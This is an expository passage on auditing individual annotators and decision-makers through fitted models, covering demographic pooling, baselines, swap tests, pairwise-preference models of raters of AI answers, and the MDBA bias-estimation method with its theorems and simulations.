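An analyst who knows annotators' demographics can pull each annotator's estimates toward the average for similar annotators instead of the average for the whole panel. Liu and colleagues proposed this for annotators with few labels. In their data on toxic comments, native English speakers labelled 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. The difference by age was smaller, with people over 30 labelling 15.1% toxic and people under 30 labelling 12.5%.

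Their model, GroupAnno, describes each annotator by a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate. Each rate has a Beta distribution as its prior, which is a standard choice for an unknown probability. The mean of the prior is

overall average + effect of each of the annotator's groups + individual effect

The model estimates these effects together with the true labels, which it also treats as unknown.

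As a simplified example, suppose the true labels are known, the prior counts as much as 20 labels and there is no individual effect. Two annotators have each recognised nine of ten toxic comments. If the first belongs to a group with an average true-positive rate of 0.70, the estimate for that annotator is (0.70 × 20 + 9)/30, or 0.77. If the second belongs to a group with an average of 0.90, the estimate is 0.90. The difference comes entirely from their demographics. Using demographics this way may be acceptable when the goal is better labels, but it is hard to defend in an audit of individuals.

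The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership improves a model that already has individual labels. They added a layer for each demographic group to a model with a shared encoder and one head per annotator. As a control, they assigned the same annotators to groups at random. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

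Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, object that this test used one attribute at a time and relied on heads, which need more than 20 or so labels per person. They combined attributes such as education, political ideology, age and race into a single description of each annotator. On toxicity labels from the same source, their best model had an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for heads. On hate speech the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

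However, heads are a weak baseline for annotators with so few labels, and Zhang and Çöltekin did not compare their model with one that learns a vector for each annotator. The choice of encoder also matters a lot. With RoBERTa, another common encoder, a model trained on majority labels without demographics reached 0.702 on hate speech, and Zhang and Çöltekin's model reached 0.710.

A detailed demographic profile can also identify a person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility on five tasks with 2,614 annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on texts with the annotator's demographics, an ID number, both or neither. For annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made little further difference. For new annotators, demographics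 barely improved predictions.

The researchers then split the familiar annotators by how common their profiles were. The improvement from demographics came mostly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. Demographics gave no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had apparently used the unique profiles to identify individuals and learned their habits.

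Zhang and Çöltekin's results may have the same explanation. They divided their data by text, so nearly all the annotators in the hate-speech test set were also in the training set. Group averages can differ, as Liu and colleagues found, and still be poor predictors of how any one member labels. An auditor who pools by group should at least check that real groups give better predictions than random ones, and test the model on annotators who were not in the training data.

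### How well models predict individuals

The broadest evidence comes from *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tests 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or ratings. The paper measures each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who gave the same text a different label. It then relates this to the algorithms' squared error on that annotator's unseen labels, divided by the squared range of the scale.

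The mean squared error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with the others (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a five-point scale, that is an increase of 0.4. So the models are least accurate for the annotators who disagree most, and these are the people most likely to interest an auditor. Part of the effect may come from annotators who disagree because they are inconsistent, and no model could predict that inconsistency.

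The number of labels an annotator had provided made no significant difference. The coefficient for having fewer labels was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003. This is surprising, since more labels should allow a model to learn more about a person. The algorithms may rely mostly on what annotators have in common, so that extra labels from one person change little. On some datasets, the average of other people's ratings of a text beat every trained model. The study is also correlational, because the researchers compared people who had labelled different amounts rather than removing labels from the same person. Mokhberian and colleagues, however, found that heads were less accurate for people with few labels, so the effect probably depends on the design.

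Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, found similar results on a harder task. Crowd workers chose a connective, such as "because", to express how two sentences were related. With five categories, a model with a learned vector for each annotator predicted annotators' individual labels with 84% accuracy, compared with 44% for a model trained on majority labels. With 17 categories, the figures fell to 44% and 28%. Workers with an average of 93 training labels were about as predictable as workers with 540. But for the group who agreed least with the majority, accuracy with 17 categories was only 25%.

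Yung and colleagues also examined four workers with clear preferences. One favoured the category for comparisons and another the category for causes and conditions, and the model reproduced both preferences. The other two often answered that there was no relation between the sentences, but the model predicted this answer much less often than they gave it. After reading the cases, the researchers concluded that these two workers fell back on "no relation" when a pair was hard to interpret, rather than choosing it because of a consistent view of the sentences.

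Whatever its cause, this habit was obvious from the workers' labels but largely missing from the model's predictions, so an analyst who studied only the model would have overlooked it. A simple precaution is to compare how often each annotator uses each label with how often the model predicts it for that annotator.

Most of the models in these studies, such as RoBERTa (2019) and Llama 3 8B (2024), are far less capable than the best current ones. Better language models may infer people's habits more accurately, although Lowmanstone and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried language models in preliminary experiments.

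### Two baselines for an audit

Before interpreting a model of one annotator, an analyst should check that it beats two simpler predictors on unseen cases. One uses only the annotator's *base rates*, meaning how often that person gives each label. The other is a model of the average annotator, trained on everyone's labels without information about who gave them.

Comparing a teacher's personal model with a model of the average teacher reveals different failures from comparing it with a constant guess. Suppose one teacher passes 70% of essays, her personal model matches 78% of her decisions, and the average model matches 80%. Her model has learned something about essays, since always predicting a pass would match only 70%, but it predicts her decisions less well than the average model does. Suppose a second teacher passes 95% of essays, his personal model matches 95% of his decisions, and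 the average model matches 75%. His model beats the average model, but always predicting a pass would be just as accurate.

Published comparisons often omit a baseline that predicts what most people would say about each text. In the 2025 competition, the organisers compared systems for predicting individuals' labels only with random guesses and with the most frequent label in the training data. A system could beat both by predicting the majority's label for each text, so beating them doesn't show that it has learned anything about individuals.

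Gantt and colleagues used a more informative score:

score = (model − baseline)/(best common prediction − baseline)

For Gantt and colleagues' categorical data, the baseline always predicts the most common label in the dataset. The best common prediction is the label most annotators gave each case, so no model that makes the same prediction for every annotator can be more accurate. A score above 1 means that using the annotator's identity has improved the model's predictions. If the baseline is right 60% of the time, the best common prediction 75% and the model 78%, the model's gain over the baseline is 18 points and the best common prediction's is 15, so the score is 18/15, or 1.2. With random intercepts, Gantt and colleagues got 1.15 for familiar annotators and 0.98 for new ones. An auditor could use the same score with each annotator's own most common label as the baseline, provided that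 several people have labelled each test case.

A personal model can beat both baselines just by combining the average annotator's view of the cases with one person's strictness. When Ren and colleagues replaced their learned offsets with numbers calculated from how often each annotator used each label, the predictions were about as good. An analyst who wants to claim that a teacher favours long essays therefore also needs to show that the teacher's personal model beats the average model with an offset for that teacher. In Ren and colleagues' study, the full set of weights beat that adjusted average model by six points.

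It is hard to test one annotator's model on held-out labels when that person has labelled few cases. If an analyst sets aside a quarter of 22 labels, the test set has only five or six, and a single label changes the accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points. Averaging the results over many annotators may show that the models work for the panel as a whole, but it cannot show that any particular person's model works.

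## Comparing the fitted models without trusted answers

Without trusted answers, an analyst can still run every annotator's model on the same cases and compare the predictions, even if no two annotators labelled the same case.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C each screened different job applicants. The table gives the probability of approval that each reviewer's model predicts for four new applications.

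| Reviewer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

A's probability is 0.2 higher than B's on every case, so these two reviewers differ only in how readily they approve. A and C have the same average, but A is much more likely to approve case 1 and C is more likely to approve case 3. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

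The typical size of the gap is no better as a summary. Ignoring signs, A differs from B by 0.2 on average, and A also differs from C by 0.2 on average. Squaring the gaps makes it possible to separate the two kinds of difference:

mean squared difference = (difference in averages)² + variance of the case-by-case differences

The first of the two terms measures a difference in overall level, and the second measures a difference in pattern. The terms are 0.04 and 0 for A and B, and 0 and 0.065 for A and C.

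Both terms depend on the choice of cases. If half of all real applications resembled case 3 and the rest were split evenly among the other three kinds, A would approve 47% and C 57%. The common cases should therefore be a random sample of the cases that annotators face. The scale also matters. The steps from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.6 to 0.8 are both 0.2 in probability, but they are 1.35 and 0.98 in log-odds, so a model that gives each reviewer only an offset on the log-odds scale could not produce both A's row and B's.

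A difference between two models can also come from how the models were fitted. Partial pooling makes annotators with few labels look more alike than they are, and when there are many annotators, some models will stand out by chance.

### Comparing judges through their models

This method suits courts because each judge normally decides different cases. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) modeled French appeal judges because recruiting judges to rule on identical files had proved impractical. The study used 18,937 rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Models trained on one judge's rulings reached F1 scores of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a model trained on the rulings of many judges. The single-judge models did not predict other judges' rulings well.

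These results are weaker evidence of personal habits than they seem. The 92.85% figure is the highest among many judges, and the courts chose the mother in 67% of rulings, so a judge who almost always ruled for the mother would be easy to predict. A model can also fail on another judge's cases because they differ from the cases it was trained on. To rule this out, the analyst would have to compare the models on the kinds of cases that both judges had often decided.

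*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled 21 magistrates who had ruled on 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. Each magistrate's model was much less accurate on the other magistrates' cases. The researchers then searched for simple rules that describe the cases on which two magistrates disagree. For example, Magistrates 4 and 9 disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. Since only one magistrate rules on each case, at least one of the two decisions being compared must be a model's prediction. A rule like this is still more useful to an auditor than an overall disagreement score, because it identifies which files to read.

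The reliability of such a rule depends on the models behind it. Small decision trees matched 75% to 100% of each magistrate's rulings, but only after the researchers excluded the 2% to 33% of cases that no good tree could explain. The magistrates also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a model that always predicted refusal would often do well.

Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases directly. Magistrates were consistent with their own rulings 76% of the time and with each other's about 55% of the time. Two magistrates who granted release at random, each at the overall rate of 17.5%, would agree 71% of the time, so the matched cases were probably not typical. The gap between 76% and 55% is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

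### The swap test

In a swap test, the analyst changes one attribute of a case, holds the rest fixed and records how far the model's prediction moves. Suppose the model fitted to one reviewer's decisions gives membership of group B a weight of −0.8 on the log-odds scale. Changing an applicant's group from A to B then lowers the predicted approval probability most for borderline applicants, for example from 0.50 to 0.31, compared with a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 for a strong applicant.

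For a linear model, the swap test only translates a weight into probabilities. It is more useful for neural networks and language models, where the effect of a swap may change direction from case to case. If extra length helps strong essays and hurts weak ones, the average effect could be zero, so the analyst should also report the spread of effects.

The alternative is to show altered cases to real people. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* while building a set of test questions about psychiatric care. Eight clinicians rated possible answers to 57 questions about triage and documentation, and the software randomly varied the patient's gender where a question allowed it. The ratings did not differ significantly by gender, but the researchers warned that they would need more than the 657 annotations they had collected for a decisive result.

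An experiment like this measures how people respond to the attribute itself, because they are randomly assigned a version. A swap test measures how the model responds, and the model learned from records in which the attribute may have been correlated with other things. But an analyst can run thousands of swaps at almost no cost, including on models of people who have left. A sensible use of the swap test is to choose which altered cases to show the annotators who are still available.

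If swapping an attribute doesn't change the model's prediction, that is weak evidence that the annotator ignores the attribute. Suppose a reviewer gives women lower scores, and the reviewer's model has learned to do the same partly from the names of women's colleges. An analyst who changes the recorded sex but not the college will underestimate the effect.

Swap tests also tend to create cases unlike any that the annotator labelled, and the model's predictions for these can be almost arbitrary. Suppose every essay the schoolteacher marked was either long and well argued or short and badly argued. Code each cue as +1 or −1. Three models with the following log-odds of a pass make identical predictions for all of those essays, but very different ones for a long, badly argued essay:

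| Log-odds of a pass | Long, well argued | Short, badly argued | Long, badly argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × argument | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| argument + length | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 × length | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The analyst cannot tell from the teacher's labels which model is right. If the analyst has fitted only the third model, a swap test will make the teacher's labels appear to depend only on length.

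*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices among AI answers. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than answers that did not. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so general hostility to the topic is unlikely. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these choices might wrongly predict that the same people would reject advice about sustainability in reply to a question about recycling.

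One safeguard is to fit several models that are about equally accurate and disregard any swap whose effect differs between them. Manchanda and colleagues could have done this, since they listed all the small decision trees that fitted each magistrate's rulings nearly as well as the best one. They used the lists to find rulings that no good tree could match, but the lists could also be used to find swaps that have the same effect in every tree.

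### Raters who choose between two AI answers

Developers often ask raters which of two AI answers is better. Let answer 1 be the one that the rater sees first. A common model of rater r is

P(r prefers answer 1) = σ(wᵣ·(x₁ − x₂) + γᵣ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds into a probability. The lists x₁ and x₂ hold features of the two answers, such as length or friendliness of tone, and wᵣ holds the rater's weights on them. The constant γᵣ is the rater's preference for whichever answer comes first. Without γᵣ, this is a version of the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. Statisticians were adding terms for order by 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026).

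The formula uses only the differences between the two answers. A feature that both answers share cancels out, so we can't learn from the rater's choice how much that feature matters to them. For example, if both answers in every pair reflect secular values, we can't tell from the data whether a rater prefers secular or traditional values. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary within pairs a dataset's *measurable preferences*.

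Suppose a rater has a length weight of 0.5 per 100 words and a position term γᵣ of 0.3. If one answer is 200 words longer than the other but otherwise alike, the rater chooses it with probability σ(1.0 + 0.3) = 0.79 when it comes first and σ(1.0 − 0.3) = 0.67 when it comes second. The average of the two log-odds, 1.0, is the effect of length, and half their difference, 0.3, is the effect of position. If the longer answer always came first, the analyst could not separate the two effects.

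A preference for the first position is easier to classify as a bias than a preference for length. When the order is random, position is unrelated to quality, so γᵣ is a bias under any standard based only on the answers themselves.

People seem to show little of this bias on average. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Appearing on the right raised an answer's log-odds of being chosen by only 0.02, which would change an even choice to 50.5%. Individual users could still have opposite biases that cancel out in the average.

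AI raters vary far more in how often they choose the first text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs and found rates from 11% to 92%. For one AI rater, two runs of the same comparison on the same day gave 11% and 49%, so even γᵣ may not be a stable property of a rater.

### Why a weight on length is not yet a bias

A rater whose fitted model puts a high weight on length may be rewarding information that the model's features do not capture, because longer answers often contain more information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that participants in the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated AI answers, tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative.

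Controlling for a measure of content only partly isolates bias. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI model score every answer for factual accuracy. With that score held fixed, the average Arena user still had a 60% chance of preferring an answer that was one standard deviation longer. But an accurate answer can leave things out, so some of this preference may be for completeness. Arena users are also choosing answers to their own questions, and some may like to read more.

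*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as a tendency to give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. To apply that definition, an analyst needs a measure of helpfulness. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses human choices as the standard. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. Under this standard, an AI judge could prefer longer answers and still be biased toward shorter ones, if its preference is weaker than people's.

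### How far individual weights can be recovered

Raters seem to differ in how much they value length. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that the weight users put on length has a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Since they assumed a normal distribution, this implies that about 9% of users prefer shorter answers. Chen and colleagues, using a different scale, found a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If those weights are also normally distributed, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers.

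This agreement concerns the population and does not identify the 9%. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent, so their estimates don't describe any particular user and may include day-to-day changes in one person's taste. Chen and colleagues estimated weights for individuals, but the median participant had held only six conversations. When they split each person's conversations into random halves, the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. They then simulated participants who truly differed as much as the estimates suggested, and the correlation for length was still only 0.04. People can therefore truly differ even though the data are too sparse to show who has which weight.

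Asking people about a specific feature can help when there are no trusted answers. In PRISM, participants who had requested shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Their survey answers about broader priorities, such as the relative importance of factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

### Readable descriptions of a rater's preferences

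An analyst who chooses the features in advance can miss preferences that nobody thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* avoids this by having a language model turn a set of choices into written principles, which should allow a language model to reproduce the choices. Movva and colleagues use a different method, with three steps:

1. An encoder turns both answers into lists of numbers, and the analyst subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features of these differences, of which about four are active for any pair.
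2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length fixed.

The researchers tested the features against written explanations that some annotators had given for their choices. The explanation matched at least one active feature in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. When used to predict choices, the features also achieved about two-thirds of a fine-tuned language model's improvement over chance.

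Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight on a feature, drawn from a normal distribution as in partial pooling. Annotators in Community Alignment differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists. The weights on that feature had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

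The researchers then learned each frequent annotator's weight on this one feature from up to 16 conversations. The resulting models predicted the person's other choices slightly better than a model with the same weights for everyone. The area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, rose by at most 1.1%. The weights therefore capture a real signal about individuals, and an auditor can read one directly as "this person likes lists less than most", but they leave most of the differences between annotators unexplained.

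He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, instead prompted a language model with examples of one rater's past choices. They recruited 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also answer "neutral". Some prompts included explanations the rater had spoken while watching a replay of their own session. With eight examples and explanations, the recommended version matched 58% of harmlessness choices and 56% of helpfulness choices, compared with 48% and 50% for the same language model without examples.

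Averaged over all versions, accuracy was 3 to 4 points higher with a rater's own examples than with someone else's, so the examples carried information about the individual. But the method did not reliably beat a constant guess of each rater's most common label. When raters disagreed with the majority, it matched their choice about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three labels. The clearest stable habit was how often a rater chose "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, this rate had a correlation of 0.73 across tasks, and an analyst can measure the rate by counting labels. The study used older language models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

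Lamparth and colleagues used a much more restrictive model for their clinicians, who had rated each possible answer from 0 to 100. They converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and fitted

P(r prefers option i to option j) = σ(γᵣ + αᵣ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

βᵢ is the appeal of option i to the whole panel, and αᵣ measures how sharply clinician r separates the options. If two options differ by 1 in appeal and γᵣ is zero, a clinician with αᵣ = 0.5 prefers the more appealing one with probability 0.62, and a clinician with αᵣ = 2 does so with probability 0.88. Both tend to prefer the same option because αᵣ is always positive. The model therefore cannot represent one clinician who favours hospital admission and another who avoids it, which is the kind of difference between A and C in the first table.

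The offset γᵣ is also hard to interpret here. Unless it is zero, the probabilities of preferring i to j and j to i do not add up to 1. That makes sense if the order in the formula represents the order on the screen, as it does for γᵣ in the model of AI answers, but these clinicians rated all five options together in random order. Lamparth and colleagues used αᵣ and γᵣ only to get cleaner estimates of the panel's preferences, and left both out of the final labels. An auditor would want to keep both and would also need separate weights for each clinician.

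### Which annotator is right

The predictions for A and C do not show which reviewer is more accurate. A's predictions are closer to the truth if applicants 1 and 2 are the qualified ones, and C's are closer if applicants 2 and 3 are. Adding more reviewers to the table would not settle this because, as with majority labels, the reviewer who disagrees with the others may be the accurate one.

Comparing annotators also misses any tendency they all share. If annotators A, B and C each mark down members of group B by the same amount, the gaps between their models' predictions will not reveal it. A swap test on any one of the models could reveal it, but whether the result counts as bias would still depend on the standard.

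## Scoring the fitted models against a small set of trusted answers

Comparing fitted models shows where annotators differ but not who is mistaken. Gold-standard labels can show who is, even for cases no annotator has seen. The analyst runs each annotator's model on the gold-standard cases and treats each prediction as an estimate of what that annotator would have decided.

Dong and colleagues' method, Machine-learning-based human Decision Bias Assessment (MDBA), is based on this idea. It suits an organisation that has a large archive of ordinary decisions and can pay experts to judge a few hundred cases carefully. For example, a company might give senior recruiters unlimited time to assess 400 applications, then use their verdicts to audit recruiters who work under time pressure.

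The method has four steps:

1. Train one model per annotator on that person's past labels.
2. Adjust each model's decision threshold separately for each group. On the annotator's own cases, the number of positive predictions divided by the number of positive labels must equal a fixed ratio c, which is the same for both groups and for all annotators.
3. Run the adjusted models on the gold-standard cases.
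4. Compute each model's true-positive rate in each group and take the difference.

Suppose the gold-standard cases include 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, and c is 1. If a recruiter's adjusted model accepts 45 of the men and 33 of the women, the estimated gap in true positive rates is 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24.

The estimate can only be as good as the gold-standard labels. The gold-standard cases must come from the same population as the annotators' cases.

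### Why the thresholds need adjusting

A model usually predicts a probability and labels the case positive if the probability is above 0.5. If it has learned little about a group, it gives most members a probability close to the group's average. When that average is 27%, few members get a probability above 0.5, so the model predicts too few positives for that group.

Suppose a recruiter has judged 900 men and 100 women and accepted 27% of each, or 243 men and 27 women. The recruiter accepts 90% of qualified applicants of either sex. At a threshold of 0.5, the model fitted to the recruiter's decisions accepts 243 men and 21 women, including 90% of the qualified men but 70% of the qualified women. The analyst would report a gap of 0.20 between qualified men and women, although the recruiter accepts both at the same rate.

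With c set to 1, the second step lowers the threshold for group B until the model accepts 27 applicants from that group too, up from 21. If the six additional applicants are qualified as often as the first 21, the model's true-positive rate for group B rises to 0.70 × 27/21 = 0.90 and the false gap disappears. If none of the six is qualified, the gap remains 0.20. The adjustment corrects the number of positive predictions but doesn't ensure that the right applicants are among them.

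The analyst must also choose c. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky described an earlier version of the method, called MBA, in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers’ Biases*. MBA tries values of c between the smallest and largest ratios that the unadjusted models produce, and keeps the one for which the models' true-positive rates in the comparison group vary least between annotators. The final version treats c as an input and gives no rule for choosing it.

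### The lemma and the two theorems

Let Y be the true answer for a case, L the annotator's label and M the model's prediction, each equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Within one group,

c = (number of cases with M = 1)/(number of cases with L = 1)

This ratio is also the model's recall divided by its precision, if the annotator's labels are treated as correct. Recall is the share of the annotator's positives that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's positives that the annotator also labelled positive. The two shares have the same numerator, so it cancels in the division.

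The theory starts from a lemma. If the model has the correct functional form, meaning that it can represent exactly how the annotator's labels depend on the features, then

M ⊥ Y | L and L ⊥ Y | M

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". In words, once we know the annotator's label, the model's prediction tells us nothing more about the truth. Likewise, once we know the prediction, the label tells us nothing more.

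Dong and colleagues then prove two theorems for models with the correct functional form and a common ratio c:

- **Theorem 1 (ranking).** If one annotator's model has a larger true-positive-rate gap than another's, the first annotator's labels also have the larger gap.
- **Theorem 2 (size).** The gap in an annotator's labels equals the gap in the model's predictions divided by c.

The proof begins with the probability that the model and the annotator both accept a truly positive case from a given group. There are two ways to write it:

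P(M=1 | Y=1) × P(L=1 | M=1, Y=1) = P(L=1 | Y=1) × P(M=1 | L=1, Y=1)

Rearranging gives

P(M=1 | Y=1)/P(L=1 | Y=1) = P(M=1 | L=1, Y=1)/P(L=1 | M=1, Y=1)

The left side is the model's true-positive rate divided by the annotator's. By the lemma, the condition Y=1 doesn't change either probability on the right, so we can drop it, leaving recall divided by precision, which is c. The model's true-positive rate is therefore c times the annotator's in each group, so the model's gap is also c times the annotator's gap. If c is the same for every annotator, ranking the annotators by their models' gaps gives the same order as ranking them by their own.

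### What the lemma requires

The lemma's proof assumes that if a model has the correct functional form, its predictions differ from the labels only by a constant. This is much more demanding than it looks, because if an annotator uses both labels, the constant must be zero and the model must reproduce every label.

The lemma can hold for a model that sometimes disagrees with its annotator, but only if the annotator's labels are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the annotator accepts some applicants whom the model rejects. For the lemma to hold, the model's prediction must carry no information about the truth among applicants the annotator accepts, so these disputed applicants are qualified as often as those whom both accept. The annotator's label must also carry no information about the truth among applicants the model rejects, so the disputed applicants are qualified as often as those whom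 both reject. Applicants whom both accept are therefore no more likely to be qualified than those whom both reject. The same argument works if the model accepts applicants whom the annotator rejects.

The theorems' conclusions can survive under a weaker condition. By Bayes' rule, within each group,

(model's true-positive rate)/(annotator's true-positive rate) = c × P(Y=1 | M=1)/P(Y=1 | L=1)

So the measured size of the gap is correct if the people the model accepts are qualified as often as the people the annotator accepts. A model can approximately meet this condition while disagreeing with its annotator on many individual cases, which may be why the method can work in practice.

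The formula also suggests keeping c close to 1. A larger c makes the model accept more doubtful cases, which are less often truly positive. A large c can also be impossible to achieve. If an annotator recognises 95% of qualified men, a c of 1.2 would require the model to recognise 114% of them.

### How random slips can reverse a ranking

The lemma does not hold when reviewers make random slips. Suppose reviewers A and B judge applicants, and 30% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified. Both reviewers' rules accept 90% of qualified men and no one unqualified, but A's rule accepts 70% of qualified women and B's accepts 75%. B never slips, while A flips 20% of all labels at random after applying the rule, for example by clicking the wrong button.

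If A's rule would accept a share t of a group, and A slips on 20% of labels, then A accepts a share 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t of that group. The slips therefore shrink any gap between groups' acceptance rates to 60% of its size.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men accepted by the rule | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qualified women accepted by the rule | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gap in the rule | 0.20 | 0.15 |
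| Qualified men accepted in the labels | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Qualified women accepted in the labels | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Gap in the labels | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Models that recover the two rules rank A as more biased. The labels rank B as more biased.

The lemma fails because A's labels match the truth less closely than A's rule does. A accepted 362 of 1,000 men. The rule also accepts 216 of these, all of them qualified. A accepted the other 146 through slips, and only six of them are qualified. Among the men A accepted, we can therefore still use the model's prediction to identify almost perfectly who is qualified.

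The threshold adjustment doesn't reliably solve the problem. A's rule accepts 270 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, while A's labels accept 362 and 326. Suppose the model's scores place every qualified applicant above every unqualified one of the same sex. The estimated gap then depends on c:

| Thresholds | Men accepted | Women accepted | Estimated gap for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 270 | 210 | 0.20 |
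| c = 1 | 362 | 326 | 0 |
| c = 0.7 | 253 | 228 | 0.12 |

When c is 1, the model has to accept more people than are qualified, so it accepts every qualified man and woman and the gap disappears. When c is 0.7, the estimate matches A's labels, but only because the model then accepts no unqualified people and A mistakenly accepts the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. For B, all three choices give 0.15.

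Theorem 2 implies that dividing by c should give the same answer for any value of c, so an analyst can repeat the calculation with several values and distrust any estimate that changes a lot.

Ranking the annotators by their rules shows whose standards are more biased, which matters for deciding whom to retrain. This ranking also matters to a developer planning to train an AI system on the labels, since the system may learn the rule and average out the slips. Ranking the annotators by their labels shows whose past decisions treated qualified men and women more unequally, which is what a regulator investigating those decisions would want to know. Error rates matter as well as equal treatment. A's labels have the smaller gap, but A rejected 38% of qualified women and B only 25%.

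### How the method performed in simulations

Both versions of the work use only simulated annotators, so neither tests the method on labels from real people. The simulations use real records from four public datasets on income, credit card defaults, promotions and hospital readmissions.

In the final version, Dong and colleagues created the true answers by fitting a logistic regression to each dataset's original labels and marking the top 20% or 30% of each sex as positive. They divided the records at random among ten annotators and gave the annotators one of two kinds of bias against women:

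- **A shifted threshold.** The annotator ranks women correctly but demands more of them than of men. The share of qualified women whom the annotators recognise runs from 54% to 90% in equal steps.
- **A wrong ordering.** The annotator misjudges how some feature, such as education, bears on women's qualifications, and so accepts the wrong women.

The researchers modeled each annotator with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They chose it partly because its functional form differs from the one that generated the labels, so the simulations violate the assumption behind the theorems.

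The researchers compared MDBA with three alternatives. Two of these, selection rates and confident learning, performed poorly, as described earlier. The third trains a single model on the gold-standard labels, uses it to predict the true answers for each annotator's cases, and scores the annotator's labels against those predictions. The researchers also tested MDBA without the threshold adjustment.

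The table gives the absolute error in the estimated gap, averaged over the four datasets and the two shares of positive cases. The column headings give the number of gold-standard cases per sex.

| Method | Shifted threshold, 100 | Shifted threshold, 400 | Wrong ordering, 100 | Wrong ordering, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDBA | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| MDBA without threshold adjustment | 0.109 | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
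| Single model of the true answers | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| Selection rates | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| Confident learning | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

With shifted thresholds, the true gaps range from 0.05 to 0.41 and average 0.23. An analyst who reported no bias for anyone would therefore be off by 0.23 on average, about the same as confident learning. An analyst who already knew the average gap and reported it for everyone would be off by 0.10. The single model of the true answers did no better than 0.10, even with 400 gold-standard cases per sex. MDBA did clearly better than 0.10 with 400 cases per sex, but only slightly better with 100. In a sample of 100 with 20% positives, each true-positive rate depends on 20 people.

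MDBA outperforms the single model because it learns from each annotator's full archive, while the single model learns only from the gold-standard labels. The advantage shrinks when the true answers are easy to predict. On the income data with wrong ordering, for example, when 20% of cases were positive, the errors with 400 gold-standard cases were 0.060 for MDBA and 0.057 for the single model. The single model might also do better if the annotators were crowd workers with a few dozen labels each, since the models trained on their labels would be poor.

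The threshold adjustment reduced the error in 60 of the 64 combinations of dataset, kind of bias, share of positives and number of gold-standard cases. The improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level in 25 of them. The error fell most on the credit data with shifted thresholds, from 0.161 to 0.089 in one setting.

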